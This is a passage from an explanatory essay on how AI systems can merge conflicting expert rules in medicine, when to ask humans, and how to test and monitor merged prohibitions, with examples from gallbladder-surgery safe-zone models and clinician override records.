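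*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives a formal method for handling such rules. Each rule has a context, a behaviour and a verdict. In the paper's example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records, then says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The later, narrower permission becomes an exception to the ban. If she then bans all sharing again, the broader ban cancels the exception. The user also chooses whether acts Karli hasn't mentioned are forbidden by default, which makes sense for sensitive acts like sharing data, or allowed, which makes sense for ordinary ones like walking. Olson and colleagues prove that the agent never concludes that Karli both permits and forbids the same act in the same context.

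This logic handles one person who changes her mind, but it doesn't carry over well to several experts. A later statement by Karli replaces an earlier one because both are hers, whereas speaking after expert A gives expert B no authority over A. With several experts, the result would depend on whom the hospital interviewed last. The system also treats an obligation as a permission. If Karli says it must share her records with her children, it may share them, but nothing makes it do so. A duty to treat a patient would likewise never make it act.

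Adding conditions also leaves less evidence for each one. If a clinician's 20 occasions are split equally among four kinds of patient, each condition rests on five. A clinician who uses an action 40 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of not using it in five occasions, but almost no chance of not using it in 20. Conditions don't help when two experts disagree about the same patient. The system must also be able to observe the condition. Jafari and colleagues point out that a crisis hotline could favour psychiatrists whose approach suits emergencies, but a general chatbot can't determine whether the next user is in crisis or just curious.

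### The responsible clinician and the common ground

A hospital could instead follow the rules of whichever clinician is responsible for the patient. The patient then receives treatment that someone believes in and can answer for, but two identical patients may be treated differently because they arrived on different shifts. The arrangement is weakest at handovers, when B may start a treatment that A stops the next morning, and it can't be used for a chatbot that no clinician supervises. It should cover only disputes of principle, because otherwise a clinician who hasn't heard about a dangerous drug interaction could keep prescribing the combination. If the dispute is about how much risk pain relief is worth, the patient arguably has a better claim to decide than any clinician.

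Another option is to offer only actions that every expert accepts, which means enforcing the union of their prohibitions. This avoids taking sides and may sacrifice very little. A chatbot could suggest professional help and also say that it is an AI, which would meet both the strictest and the most lenient psychiatrist's standards for stating limits, though the one who cared most about engagement might find the reply colder. In harder cases, the experts all accept only a few actions or none, as in the example above, where no treatment satisfies all three rule sets.

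A system that advises a person can show all the options and the objections to each. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) recommends that models mark a view as one of several reasonable ones, point out when the user's view conflicts with others, and change position only because of new evidence or arguments, not because the user insists. This approach takes more of the clinician's time and doesn't help a machine that has to act alone.

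### When to stop and ask

Such a machine can stop and ask someone. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) treats this as a decision that depends on whether the action is reversible, how bad a mistake would be, and how much it costs to ask. In a simple version, the system should ask if

(chance that the answer changes the action) × (harm that the change prevents) > cost of asking.

Asking about the facts first makes sense because, in Borgohain and Mariathas's data, disagreement was higher when context was missing but not when the medicine was uncertain. Asking about the patient's kidneys, for example, may therefore settle more disputes than asking about principles.

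If the facts are clear but the rule isn't, the system can ask the question that best separates the candidate rules. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) had a robot set a table in the way whose chance of being acceptable was closest to 50 per cent, then asked its teacher whether it was. In the hospital example, that would mean asking about P or Q, not R. In simplified form, if the system asks whether P is acceptable and the answer is yes, only set 1 remains. If the answer is no, sets 2 and 3 remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A hospital would have to describe the treatment instead of trying it.

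In simulations, robots that chose their questions this way learned rules closer to the true ones than robots that only watched demonstrations or asked about random attempts. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah also had 27 people each teach a robot with two demonstrations and three questions. The robot set the table correctly in every test, though its most probable rule set was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 teachers. The method assumes one teacher whose answers are always correct. If the three rule sets belong to three clinicians with different principles, their honest answers about P will tell the system nothing new, and it would be more useful to ask who decides for this patient.

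In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that starts with no knowledge of an environment where some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks a mentor what to do when a situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that, over time, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, and so does the average amount by which its reward falls short of the mentor's.

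The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. The agent also asks only when a situation is unfamiliar, but experts can disagree about familiar situations. A, B and C had 60 occasions between them to take action 3, so an agent trained on their records would find the next one familiar. Because the theorem compares the agent with a single mentor, it doesn't determine what to do when two mentors give different answers. Here it fits better to treat disagreement among the experts as a reason to call a human or act more cautiously, as Jafari and colleagues suggest.

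If nobody is available to ask, a system can abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that have no mentor and decline to act when a situation looks too unfamiliar. This protects people only if doing nothing is safe. Clinicians E and F forbade leaving their patient untreated, so abstaining would break both rules. If a system has to wait for an answer, someone must choose in advance the default treatment it will give in the meantime.

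### Models that stay certain when doctors are split

A language model's uncertainty looks like a poor guide to when a hospital should ask a person to settle these disputes rather than let the model do it, judging by *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations that favour different values. In one, for example, a doctor could respect a psychiatric patient's wish to leave or hold the patient for safety. Twenty-five American physicians chose one recommendation for each case, and 12 language models answered each case ten times.

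In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models, the median was zero. The models' answers varied no more on cases that divided the physicians than on cases that didn't, with an average correlation of −0.005. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, so that the models could decline, about 99 per cent of responses still recommended one option.

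The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it sets ten answers from one model against answers from 25 different people. A single physician answering the same case ten times might be just as consistent, but the study didn't test this. The cases also left little room for a third option or a delay, so they provide little evidence of whether models would consult someone in practice. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

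Consistency matters more for a model than for a doctor because a hospital's model applies the same priorities to everyone, whereas a patient who dislikes one physician's priorities can get a second opinion. Most of the models' priorities were within the range of the individual physicians', but four models gave patient autonomy a weight of only 6 to 13 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group.

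Models may be better at describing a dispute than at signalling one by varying their answers. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge how urgently patients need care, includes one physician's review of 20 highly ambiguous cases. The physician agreed with GPT-5.4's rating in only 10 cases, but scored its description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. The physician agreed with the median rating of an expert panel in just 6. This is one person's opinion of a few cases, but it suggests that a model could explain what is in dispute and leave the choice to a person. When to involve that person should depend on the experts' own records, not on how confident the model seems.

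### Who may set the limits

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), distinguishes three goals for AI systems meant to respect differing values: presenting the range of views that people support, following a specified perspective, and giving each answer as often as people do. For action 3, a system could explain both positions, follow the responsible clinician's rules, or take the action for two-thirds of patients because two of the three clinicians allow it. The last option would treat identical patients differently at random. So the models' failure to reproduce the physicians' split is not necessarily a fault in a system that has to act. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how to act on it.

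Some rules must be the same for every user. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes that people must eventually settle on one answer for a shared safety policy, so its legitimacy depends on how they reach it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes systems that let users or deployers choose between values within safe boundaries. *Position* (2026) also supports adapting to real differences in values above a fixed floor, but leaves open to debate where that floor should be. In a hospital, the ban on giving a drug to a patient with a known severe allergy to it would be part of the floor, but the dispute over pain relief and bleeding probably would not.

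Someone still has to set that limit. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites work that treats who has the authority to choose, and in which contexts, as part of the problem. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report who defines a safety limit and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) recommends recording what the limit excludes, why, who decided and who dissented, and giving people a way to appeal. Jafari and colleagues add that a panel of psychiatrists leaves out patients and carers, whose views might conflict with those of all three psychiatrists.

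Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, applies these principles to robots that must decide whom to help first. The organisation approves a short menu of priority rules, such as "most urgent first" or "first come, first served". Authorised staff choose one for each shift, and the robot tells people which rule is in force. Anyone the robot keeps waiting can challenge that decision and ask for a member of staff, but can't change the rule for everyone. Ng argues that a hidden default would conceal a choice about values, while letting every user change the settings would invite conflict and burden people who are short of time.

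For action 3, a hospital committee could approve both A's rule and the one B and C follow, and exclude any rule that ignores the risk of bleeding. The responsible clinician would choose between the two approved rules, the system would display the choice, and a patient or nurse could ask for a review. This requires a committee with the time and authority to maintain the menu. Ng has not tested the design and warns that some people may find the challenge procedure hard to use or not worth the trouble.

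## Testing the reconciled rules before and during use

A committee approving a merged list of prohibitions has no correct list to compare it with. The easiest check is to measure how often the merged rules match what clinicians A, B and C do, but even worthless rules could score well. Suppose each clinician tossed a coin to decide whether to avoid each action. A majority vote among the three would still match each of them 75 per cent of the time, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. It would match a fourth coin-tossing clinician only 50 per cent of the time.

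### Predicting an expert left out of the merger

A fairer test is to merge the rules without one clinician, predict what that clinician avoids, and repeat this for each clinician in turn. The hospital should leave out all of a clinician's records rather than a random share of everybody's. Otherwise A's habits would be in both the training and test data, and the rules would score well for copying them. Rules merged from B and C alone would allow action 3, so A's 20 refusals would count against them. The committee should take this as a warning that the rules may fit the next clinician it hires just as badly, though the result doesn't prove that A is right.

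It is hard to know what score to expect. Suppose again that one action in ten is dangerous, and that an expert avoids 90 per cent of dangerous actions and 20 per cent of harmless ones, as in the earlier example. A perfect list of prohibitions would match this expert on 81 per cent of actions. A list that forbids nothing would match on 73 per cent, only eight points lower.

Counting the two kinds of mismatch separately helps, but not enough. The list that forbids nothing allows every action the expert avoids, but even the perfect list allows two-thirds of them, because those are harmless. An expert's behaviour can therefore point to possible missed dangers and false prohibitions, but it can't confirm them. The test also doesn't detect errors that all the experts share, though leaving out someone who trained elsewhere makes it more likely to find errors common to the rest.

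### Cases with known answers

The hospital can measure the two error rates directly by planting actions that research has already shown to be dangerous or safe. The dangerous ones could include giving a drug to a patient with a known severe allergy to it, and the safe ones should be treatments that look risky. Planting more cases makes the estimates more precise. If the rules catch all of 10 planted dangers, they could still be missing up to 26 per cent of similar dangers, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If they catch all of 60, the limit falls to about 5 per cent.

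Settled cases also tend to be easy, because everyone has heard of them. A harder test uses dangers that researchers established only after the recordings ended. The rules will probably miss many of these, and the number missed gives some idea of how much the experts didn't know.

The hospital can also plant whole records by simulating clinicians who follow a known rule but have habits and make occasional mistakes, then check whether the learner recovers the rule. Researchers could count false prohibitions in the grid experiments because they had set the rules themselves. However, simulated clinicians make only the mistakes that a programmer thought of.

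Questions with known answers can also screen the experts. In *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) recruited surgeons to judge videos of operations for a competition between AI models. Candidates had to match expert ratings on at least 75 per cent of an exam, and 27 of the 67 who took it passed. Such an exam keeps out careless raters, but the answers to this one were also experts' opinions, so it may have excluded competent surgeons who disagreed with them.

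### Comparing the rules with harm

The most convincing evidence would be that fewer patients are harmed when clinicians follow the rules, but serious harm is usually too rare for a single hospital to detect a reduction. For example, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in about 0.15 to 0.36 per cent of gallbladder removals. If a set of rules halved the rate from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent, a trial would need about 16,000 operations with the rules and 16,000 without them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

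A less serious but more common harm is easier to study. In *Decoding surgical skill* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues collected videos of 75 gallbladder removals, and two senior surgeons rated the skill shown in each. None of the patients had a bile duct injury and 68 had liver burns, so neither outcome was much use for distinguishing good surgery from bad. Injuries to the gallbladder's blood vessels were more useful, occurring in 8 of the 26 lowest-rated operations and 3 of the other 49. However, the surgeons rated skill from these same videos, so seeing an injury may have lowered their ratings.

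A hospital could have reviewers judge whether clinicians followed the merged rules, preferably without knowing how the patients fared, and then compare how often this kind of harm occurred when the rules were followed and when they were broken. But the comparison covers only actions that somebody took. A, B and C all avoided action 1, so their records can't show whether it would have hurt anyone.

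### Looking for dead ends

A computer can check whether the rules permit at least one treatment for every patient, without needing an answer key or outcomes. It goes through past patients, lists the available treatments for each and counts those that the rules permit. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient already give 1,024 combinations, and past patients won't cover them all, so the hospital should generate the missing ones and check those too.

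Tests of the merged rules need to cover sequences of decisions, because a series of permitted actions can lead to a situation where every action is forbidden. Suppose the rules forbid giving a sedative for more than 72 hours and also forbid stopping it abruptly. Every decision before hour 72 has a permitted option, but at hour 72 there is none for a patient still on the full dose. To find such cases, a computer marks every situation with no permitted action as a dead end. It then forbids any action that could lead to a dead end, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the sedative example, staff would have to start reducing the dose early enough to stop it safely by hour 72. A clinician should also review patients for whom only one option remains, since that option may be to leave a very ill person untreated.

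### Safe and unsafe zones in gallbladder surgery

Surgeons who remove a gallbladder through small incisions have to cut the duct that drains it without cutting the main bile duct nearby. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97 per cent of which happened mainly because the surgeon misread the anatomy. Several research groups have therefore trained models to mark where it is safe to cut.

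*Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) describes how surgeons define the zones. The safe or "Go" zone lies close to the lower edge of the gallbladder, where cutting is unlikely to cause a major injury. The unsafe or "No-Go" zone lies deeper and includes the tissue around the main bile duct. The area between the two is unmarked.

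Experts drew these zones on still images, and nobody inferred them from where surgeons cut. Research on the zones can therefore show how well merged expert judgements hold up under testing, but not whether a learner can infer prohibitions from behaviour.

Madani, Namazi and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*, developed the model GoNoGoNet using 2,627 frames from videos of 290 operations, performed by 153 surgeons in 37 countries. Fernicola, Palomba and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, report that three expert surgeons marked the zones in each frame and a fourth, who specialised in liver and bile duct surgery, reviewed their markings. The review settled disagreements before training, so the model learned one version of each zone. The training labels would therefore not show which boundaries the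 surgeons had disputed.

*Validation of an artificial intelligence platform* (Laplante, Namazi and colleagues, 2023) then tested the model on 47 frames from 25 newly collected videos. Six outside experts drew the zones, and the researchers combined their drawings based on how much the experts agreed on each pixel. F1 here measures how well the model's zone overlaps the experts' zone, and sensitivity is the share of the experts' zone that the model found.

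| | Safe zone, development | Safe zone, outside experts | Unsafe zone, development | Unsafe zone, outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Tests during development compared the model's output with markings by the same team of surgeons who had marked its training data. With new experts and new videos, its F1 score for the safe zone fell by 0.12, about three times the standard error, while its score for the unsafe zone hardly changed. Surgeons may agree more about where the danger is than about how far the safe area extends, but the videos and the method of combining the drawings also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

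Accuracy can be high here despite many misses, as it was for the radiologists who checked the asbestos workers' X-rays. The figures from Laplante and colleagues imply that the safe zone covers only about 11 per cent of a typical frame, so a model that never marked anything as safe would be about 89 per cent accurate.

Even F1 can fail to distinguish false prohibitions from missed dangers. In the outside test, GoNoGoNet found 52 per cent of the experts' safe zone, and 70 per cent of what it marked as safe was inside that zone. Corallino and colleagues list a later model by Protserov and colleagues that found 82 per cent of the safe zone, but only 48 per cent of what it marked as safe was inside. Their F1 scores are almost the same, 0.58 and 0.57, although the first model is too cautious and the second too permissive.

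How serious these errors are depends on what surgeons do in the unmarked area. If they treat it as forbidden, GoNoGoNet rules out about half of the tissue the experts consider safe to cut. If they treat it as permitted, the model allows them to cut in about a fifth of the tissue the experts consider unsafe.

### Operations that ended in injury

Comparing rules with actual harm is more informative than measuring their agreement with a panel. Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023), in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 operations on inflamed gallbladders that experts had judged safe. The share of the surgeons' contacts with tissue outside the safe zone was 33.6 percentage points higher in the operations with an injury.

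This suggests that the zones do reflect risk. But the contacts that caused the injuries fell in all three areas:

| Where the injuring contact fell | Operations |
|---|---|
| Unsafe zone | 4 |
| Unmarked area | 5 |
| Safe zone | 2 |

A warning limited to the unsafe zone would have covered only four of the 11 injuries. A warning everywhere outside the safe zone would have covered nine, but it would have sounded in operations that went well too. Suppose it sounded in 82 per cent of operations with an injury and in only 10 per cent of the others. If surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.3 per cent of operations, about 40 operations would have a false alarm for every one with a true alarm. Prescribers override most drug alerts, and surgeons might well ignore these warnings too.

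The two injuries in the safe zone are the most worrying, because Khalid and colleagues had already set the model's probability threshold for that zone as high as it would go. With only 11 injuries in total, the true share of injuries that occur in the safe zone could be from about 2 to 52 per cent.

Easy cases may also make these models look better than they are. Madani and colleagues' dataset left out operations in which the surgeon removed only part of the gallbladder, which surgeons often do when the anatomy is too unclear to continue safely. Alapatt and colleagues left out operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, which describes a newer model, a surgeon chose training images in which the anatomy was clearly visible. That model's danger zone lies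 below a line through three anatomical landmarks, which helps with testing. If two surgeons draw different zones, testers can check whether they placed a landmark differently or disagree about the definition.

Cosma and colleagues reviewed 39 reports on models that recognise anatomy or assess safety in these operations. Twenty-four had not gone beyond development or internal testing, eight had tested a model on later patients or at other hospitals, and six had tried one in live operations. Only one had followed a model in regular use, and it measured how surgeons worked, not how patients fared. None of the studies showed fewer bile duct injuries.

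### Keeping the disagreements in the test

Instead of having a reviewer settle disagreements, Alapatt and colleagues kept them. Their competition concerned three conditions that surgeons should meet before cutting, such as having only two structures visibly entering the gallbladder. Three surgeons independently judged each of 1,000 video clips and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. One part of the competition scored models against the majority verdict. Another used a "soft" label, which for each condition is the average over the three surgeons of

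0.5 + (verdict − 0.5) × confidence,

where the verdict is 1 if the surgeon thinks the condition is met and 0 if not. Suppose two surgeons say yes with confidence 0.8 and 0.6, and one says no with confidence 0.4. Their values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so the label is 0.67, while the majority verdict is simply yes. The score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the label, so a model that is certain of the answer loses points when the surgeons aren't. The best entry reduced this kind of error by more than 80 per cent compared with earlier methods.

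Alapatt and colleagues also scored each model separately by country, camera maker and type of surgery, and ranked the models by roughly their worst results instead of their averages. A hospital could do the same for its wards, because rules that work well overall may be dangerous in a ward with different patients.

Experts in such tests should give their verdicts before they see the system's. Corallino and colleagues review a study by Endo and colleagues in which surgeons changed 27 per cent of their markings after seeing a model's output, and 70 per cent of the changes were considered safer. Such changes may be good for patients, but the surgeons' agreement with the model is then no longer independent evidence. Training creates the same problem more slowly. *Education in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a mobile game that teaches trainees the zones using feedback from AI models. If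 those trainees later serve on a validation panel, they may agree with a model partly because they learned the zones from AI feedback.

### Watching the rules in use

The hospital can first run the rules without showing the results to anyone, recording what they would have forbidden. It can then introduce them in one place and correct faults before using them more widely. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* describes this approach for a system that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. The researchers found faults in live operations and changed the software, equipment and display between sessions. They plan a larger series at one hospital before trying the system at several.

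Once the rules affect care, the hospital should record each override with the rule, the patient's condition, the reason, the outcome and the clinician's name. The name helps the hospital work out why a rule is being overridden. If one clinician makes all the overrides, that clinician may have a different rule or a bad habit. If many clinicians on one ward override the rule, it probably lacks an exception that their patients need. If B overrides a prohibition that the learner inferred from B's own record, the learner may have mistaken a preference for a rule.

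The committee should reopen a rule when its overrides cluster, but some clusters occur by chance. Suppose clinicians normally override a rule 10 per cent of the times it applies. In a month when it applies 50 times, the chance of 12 or more overrides is about 0.3 per cent. But if the hospital has 200 rules like this, at least one will reach 12 in nearly half of all months. Waiting until the same rule has a second unusual month removes nearly all these false alarms. If a rule may be blocking urgent treatment, the committee should look into the first cluster at once.

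Overrides can reveal rules that forbid safe actions, but not dangers the rules fail to cover, because nobody has to override a rule that doesn't exist. To find those dangers, someone should check after each serious injury whether the rules allowed the action that caused it. If the system refuses forbidden actions outright, clinicians can't override it, so they need a way to request exceptions, and the hospital should count those requests instead.

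The hospital should estimate the rules again when clinicians join or leave, or when new drugs, equipment or research change practice. However, the new records will partly reflect the old rules. Suppose the system wrongly forbids an action, and clinicians have 200 opportunities to take it over the next year. The records will show that they took it 0 times out of 200, which looks like strong support for the prohibition. The new estimate should therefore use only choices that the system did not restrict, such as those at a hospital that doesn't use it.

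### Recording where each rule came from

A committee can't reopen a rule sensibly without knowing why it exists. For actions 2, 3 and 4, the record might look like this:

| | Evidence | Decision | Reason to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 | A 0/20, B 0/20, C 1/20 | Forbid, treating C's use as a slip | C explains that the use was deliberate |
| Action 3 | A 0/20, B 9/20, C 8/20 | Leave to the responsible clinician | New data on the risk of bleeding |
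| Action 4 | B 0/20, C 0/20, A had no opportunity | Forbid | A starts treating such patients and uses it |

The record should also include the dates, the assumed reward, the merging rule and any dissent. If the hospital later discovers that a supervisor made some of the choices attributed to A, it can remove those choices and merge the lists again. The prohibition on action 2 would then depend on B's record and on the assumption that C slipped. The prohibition on action 4 would not change, because A never contributed to it. If the hospital had instead trained a single network on everyone's demonstrations, it would have to retrain it to find out which rules depended on A.

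A withdrawn rule should stay on file with the reason for its withdrawal. Otherwise the next round of learning may infer it again from the same demonstrations.
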